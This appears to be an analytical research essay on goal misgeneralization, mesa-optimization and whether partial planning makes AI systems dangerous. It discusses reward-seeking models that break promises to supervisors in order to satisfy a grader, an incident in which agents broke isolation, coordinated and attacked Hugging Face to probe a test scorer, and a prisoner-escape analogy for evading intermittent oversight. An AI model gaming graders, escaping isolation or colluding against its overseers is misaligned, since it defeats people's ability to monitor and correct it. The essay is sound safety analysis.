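The explanation for why people lack a wish for genetic fitness depends heavily on how evolution works, because it relies on our ancestors having no concept of fitness, reasoning arriving late, and selection being slow. Developers can give an AI system the concept of its intended goal early and retrain the system within months, so AI systems don't have to fail for the same reasons.

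The problem with proxies arises in training as well as in evolution. If two goals lead to the same behavior throughout training, the training results can't show which one a system has acquired. Planning also helps with whatever goal the planner has, whether that goal came from evolution or training.

Trained AI systems can also mix search with fixed rules. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, the best amount of built-in search doesn't depend on the base optimizer's optimization budget, once that budget is large enough. If gradient descent has a much larger budget than evolution but needs the same amount of optimization to build a given amount of search, all of the extra goes into tuned rules. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar "wild guess" about Llama 3.1 405B, that it is an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns with some deeper structures. They estimate that it can perform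 at most about 500 steps in sequence for each word or word fragment it produces.

The figures for how much people plan don't carry over to trained AI systems, because they reflect how brains work and what people do all day. Newer language models can get past the limit of 500 by writing out long chains of reasoning and using them in later steps. Developers can also let the same model reason for longer on one task than on another, so the share of its behavior that comes from planning may not be fixed.

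## What partial optimization implies for risk

Whether a language model gets riskier as it reasons for longer depends on what "risk" means. A mayfly that never plans can lose every egg she has, while a couple who plan carefully may give up only any children beyond their second. Planning doesn't cause a total loss in either case, but it affects other things, such as how easily anyone could prevent the loss.

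### Four parts of the risk

The chance of divergence is how likely a system is to act against the standard it was selected by, which is fitness for an animal and the training objective for a program. Size is how much worse the system does by that standard when it diverges. Reach is how far the system can carry the divergence into situations it never met during selection. Correction is how easily the system or someone else can fix the problem.

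| Case | Chance | Size | Reach | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfly on an asphalt bridge | Planning plays no part | All her eggs | Surfaces that reflect light as water does | Easy for people who change the lamps or the surface |
| Person who overeats | Food makers' planning raises it, and the eater's own lowers it | Unclear, perhaps close to zero | Any food that suits the appetite, including new recipes | Hard for the eater, who may welcome help |
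| Couple using contraception | Planning creates most of it | Often several children | Any home, job or country, and any method that works | Easy for the couple if they change their minds, hard for others |
| Planner who wants only to spread genes | Planning lowers it | Small, from mistakes | The planner carries the pursuit of fitness, not a divergence, into new situations | The planner fixes mistakes but would resist a new goal |

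Planning can make divergence from genetic fitness more or less likely, depending on what the planner wants. The same ability that lets a couple avoid a third child would let someone who wanted to spread their genes have hundreds of children. The size of the divergence also has no simple relation to planning, since a mayfly that lays its eggs on asphalt loses all of them without planning at all.

Organisms that plan more tend to diverge from genetic fitness in a wider range of situations. A mayfly lays her eggs on a dry surface only if it reflects light the way water does. A couple who move to a country where their usual contraceptive pill isn't available can look for another method, even one that looks nothing like the pill.

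Planning makes a behavior harder to correct if the planner wants to keep it, and easier if she doesn't. Romanian couples found ways around the ban on abortion because they still wanted small families. But someone who wants to stop overeating may plan ahead by keeping ice cream out of the house.

A rough way to combine the four is to multiply them:

$$\text{expected loss} = p \times s \times m \times t$$

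The expected loss is $p \times s \times m \times t$, where $p$ is the chance of divergence, $s$ is the loss per day in one kind of situation, $m$ is the number of kinds of situation in which it happens, and $t$ is the number of days until someone corrects it. Suppose a program that only follows rules has $p = 0.5$, $s = 10$, $m = 1$ and $t = 3$, for an expected loss of 15. A program that plans has the same $p$ and $s$, but it carries the fault into 20 kinds of situation and works around the first attempts to fix it, so correction takes 30 days. Its expected loss is 3,000, or 200 times as much. These numbers are invented, and the four quantities actually affect each other. For example, people may notice a fault sooner if it appears in more kinds of situation.

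### A lunar lander that doesn't search

When Barnett first objected to the term "mesa-optimizer", he had no concrete example of a dangerous system that doesn't search, but he offered one in a follow-up post. His "switch-case agent" repeatedly checks which of several states the world is in and carries out the actions stored for that state, without ever comparing actions by their results.

In Barnett's illustration, a program learns to land a spacecraft in a simulator where the landing pad is always red. Two flags identify the pad, but the program relies on its color. If there is red ground to the left, the program fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if the red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. On a moon with blue pads and a red crater, these three rules competently guide the craft into the crater. Barnett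 conceded that a gentle landing in a crater is hardly a catastrophe, and suggested imagining a vehicle that veers into it instead.

The program located the red ground correctly, so calling it mistaken about where the pad is would be only a figure of speech, as Barnett pointed out. We therefore can't expect it to correct itself as it learns more about the moon.

Hubinger replied that a complicated agent of this kind still looked to him like an optimizer, with an objective that depends on the situation. Barnett disagreed, and described a man who is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent a function that the man maximizes, but it is simpler to say that he follows the instruction. Hubinger thought that objectives that switch like this were natural enough and that researchers could read them fairly easily from a network. He worried more about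 a system whose objective keeps changing because of its own optimizing, as he thought happens in humans. A student might choose medicine for the salary and come to care mainly about her patients.

Later experiments support Barnett's point that a system can competently do the wrong thing without much search. He had suggested a game in which an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a version in which only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. The agent was a feedforward network, which turns each picture of the game into an action through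 a fixed series of layers. It could do a little searching within those layers, but a rule such as "go to the nearest key" would explain the behavior just as well.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by behavior alone. It occurs when a system could achieve the intended goal in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally, so the definition covers both the lunar lander and a full optimizer.

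### How much danger needs planning

Wei Dai accepted that a system might misfire without planning but wanted to know how such a system could be dangerous. He asked Barnett for examples of people who had been highly dangerous without explicitly searching among plans, and said that the September 11 attackers must have searched this way. Barnett answered that if humans are dangerous but aren't mesa-optimizers, then danger doesn't require mesa-optimizers. The inference is valid, but the premise that humans aren't mesa-optimizers relies on a strict reading of the definition, and the answer doesn't include the example Dai asked for.

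People can cause serious harm without planning it. In a crowd crush, each person moves forward a step and hundreds can die, though nobody intended harm. People also spread deadly infections by shaking hands. But these harms depend on particular surroundings, and organizers can often prevent the next crush by moving a barrier. The September 11 attackers chose targets, learned to fly and looked for gaps in airport security. If one gap had closed, they could have looked for another. Dai's example is therefore good evidence that planning extends the reach of harm and makes it harder to correct, but it doesn't show that all serious harm requires planning.

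Hubinger thought that a system needs optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he remained quite uncertain. Barnett answered that a switch-case agent could call very powerful subroutines, such as ones that prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that finding a route is itself a search. The commenter imagined a program that cries if it is in pain, walks forward smiling if it sees an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action likely to produce the most grandchildren. The two fixed rules hardly change how much of an optimizer the program is.

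Barnett replied that the fault in his example lies in a fixed rule that picks the wrong destination, not in the search, which then finds an efficient route there. This is a more plausible picture of a dangerous system than three rules for firing thrusters. It also concedes much of Hubinger's point, because the search makes the system capable. They still disagree about where to look for the fault, since a researcher who inspected only the search would find nothing wrong with it.

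Competence can increase the size of a loss even without planning. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skillfully and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though it could observe its own losses throughout.

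In another of their experiments, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As it got better at chopping, it cleared most of its simulated forests completely and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees. In a version where a fully cleared forest could not grow back, the damage was permanent. An agent that had looked ahead and wanted a steady supply of trees would have avoided this, so planning can also make a system safer.

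### A small amount of planning

A system may not need to plan very often to be dangerous. One commenter imagined a prisoner, Bob, who plans for an hour a day and spends half of that hour gathering information and only the other half thinking about how to escape. The commenter wrote that Alice, who is obsessed with escape, would find a good plan sooner, but that she and Bob differ only in degree.

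How much this difference matters depends on how often correction happens. Suppose a good escape plan takes 200 hours of thought. Alice thinks for 16 hours a day and has a plan in less than two weeks, while Bob thinks for half an hour a night and needs 400 nights. If both are serving ten years, both will probably escape. But if the prison changes its locks and routines every six months, making old ideas useless, only Alice gets out.

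The share of its time that a system spends planning matters more when its overseers act quickly. But even a small share of a fast system's time can contain a lot of thinking. If Bob thought a thousand times faster, his 400 nights would shrink to about ten hours.

Another participant in that discussion preferred to describe the risk without mentioning optimizers, as the possibility that a system's capabilities carry over to new situations while its objective doesn't. The participant added that the definition still matters because it affects which solutions people try. If every dangerous system stored a clear objective, researchers could look for it in the network and check it, but the participant doubted that this would work for a system like Bob.

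### Whether stronger optimization widens a small mismatch

Soares argues that even a small mismatch between goals becomes serious once a system optimizes hard. He hopes it is uncontroversial that people don't maximize their genetic fitness. His more contested claim is that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human goals include fitness, the future would not be very good. The best option for a given goal often lies at an extreme, where two goals that agree in ordinary cases can differ widely. For instance, parents would still love their children even if the children no longer had genomes.

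A simple model shows what must be true for this argument to hold. Suppose every option has two scores, one for how well it gives the planner what it wants and one for fitness. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The planner picks the option with the highest first score. The table gives expected fitness scores.

| Options searched | Best fitness available | Fitness of the planner's choice | Shortfall |
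|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

As Soares would expect, the shortfall more than triples as the search gets larger. But the fitness of the planner's choice triples too, so a growing mismatch doesn't by itself mean that stronger optimization makes things worse.

Stronger search does reduce fitness if the planner's goal diverges from fitness among the options that only a strong search can find. Suppose the planner starts with ten ordinary options, where the correlation between its goal and fitness is 0.9, and then discovers a million new ones, where the correlation is zero. The planner will almost certainly prefer one of the new options, and the expected fitness of its choice will fall from 1.39 to 0. Contraception was a new option of this kind, because it separated sex from births. Goals can also compete for a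 limited resource, as a career and a fourth child compete for a mother's time.

Soares's argument is therefore sound under certain conditions, and planning makes those conditions more likely because inventors search for such options. He also mentions the common reply that an AI would have limited computing power and live among others who treat it better if it is trustworthy, so it might acquire niceness for the same reasons humans did. He calls this wishful thinking but defers his case against it.

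If Anyone Builds It similarly claims that whenever a technology has offered people more of what they like at the expense of fitness, "humanity has taken the bargain". Its examples are tasty food and sex without reproduction. It predicts that AI systems will invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to genetic fitness.

The claim fits the birth figures fairly well, since contraception prevents at least fifty births for every IVF baby, but it is too strong as a rule without exceptions. Heroin has been available for more than a century, and most people have never tried it. Dynomight points out that one could imagine people inventing birth control and then no longer having babies. Instead, people use planning to have children, by freezing eggs and paying for difficult treatments.

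These efforts don't show that people still pursue fitness itself, since many of the infertile patients in the Belgian and Dutch survey would accept a child without a genetic tie in return for a modest benefit. They planned for a child, and a child usually carries its parents' genes because most couples still have no easier way to get one. Planning protects fitness here only as long as the wish for children remains a good proxy for it.

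The commenter who thought that people insist on having a real child guessed that humans evolved to resist fakes in the areas that matter most, and found some hope for AI in this. A simpler explanation is that parents want an actual child, not just the feeling of having one. An AI might likewise refuse fake versions of whatever it wanted, but that would help people only if it wanted the right thing.

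### Proxies that survive training

In the coin game that Langosco and colleagues used, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made a large difference. This kind of correction works when developers can create situations in which pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal, but they can't do this for some proxies.

Developers usually train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores answers. A model might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. If its beliefs are accurate, it behaves just like a model with the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so more varied training does not push it to change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents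 describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and another copy on documents describing the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The increase appeared on only some of the tests, and these versions weren't products that people used. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on context. A model may rely on rules of thumb in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders in tasks that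 resemble its training.

Retraining can also leave an old goal partly in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to find objects of a particular shape and color in mazes. Most of them learned to seek one object and then went through a second stage of training with another. When given pairs of objects they had never had to choose between, the agents still favored features of the first object, even when those features had played no part in the second stage. Their choices were consistent enough that a single ranking of objects for each agent, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted its more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Maze agents are far simpler than language models, so this shows only that old goals can persist.

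An incident in July 2026 showed how planning toward a proxy, in this case a better test score, can lead AI agents to do harm outside their task. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed primarily aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

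The evidence about their motives has limits. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to review the records, and couldn't be confident they would notice if it had lied.

### Whether longer reasoning makes failures more erratic

A system that plans for longer may lose track of what it is doing, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it pursues its goal steadily. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that more intelligent creatures, including humans, tend to be less coherent. If so, a superhuman AI would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly.

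Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea on language models. They gave each model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is error in a consistent direction, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimizer. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

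*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical reply, objects that the share of error due to variance is weak evidence about danger. Variance can make up a large share of a system's error even when both kinds of error are tiny, and a rock counts as extremely coherent by this measure. The tasks in the study also had clear targets. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent error would come to dominate if developers trained capable models on a badly specified objective. They tested language models from 2025, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later worked together on projects for days.

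Sohl-Dickstein's own rule of thumb, described in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, may be more useful for partial optimizers. He suggests that the capability a system applies to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. A system with a capability of 20 that uses half of it coherently applies 10 to the goal, while one with a capability of 200 that uses a tenth coherently applies 20. So a system can become less coherent and still get better at pursuing a wrong goal.

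### Which arguments need a full optimizer

The modest version of the argument for risk doesn't require a full optimizer. On this version, training can leave a system with a goal or rule that differs from what its developers wanted, and the system may follow it competently in new situations. The lunar lander can do this without planning. A system that sometimes plans in service of the wrong goal can also find new ways to pursue that goal and get around attempts to stop it. Risk is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what the planning is for and how quickly people can respond.

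The more ambitious version of the risk argument is that a slightly wrong goal will lead a powerful system to remake the world to serve that goal. This requires a system that pursues the same goal in nearly everything it does and never has enough. Human drives rarely work this way. Hunger stops after a meal, and most couples who want children stop at two or three even if they could afford more. A partial optimizer with similar limits could still do great harm, but it wouldn't necessarily pursue its goal until nothing else was left.

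Concern for status is less reassuring, because people who compete for status may never have enough of it. A partial optimizer might have one drive like this alongside many that are easy to satisfy. If most of its planning came to serve that drive, it could behave much like a full optimizer in the situations that matter most, even if it relied on habit for everything else.

Partial optimization also makes a dangerous system harder to recognize. A full optimizer with a wrong goal would have to pretend whenever people were watching, and it might slip up. Bob doesn't have to pretend for most of the day, because he enjoys the library. A guard who watched him at random moments would usually see an ordinary prisoner. Developers who test a model mainly on everyday tasks could miss the danger in the same way, so they also need to test it where it has time to plan and something to gain.
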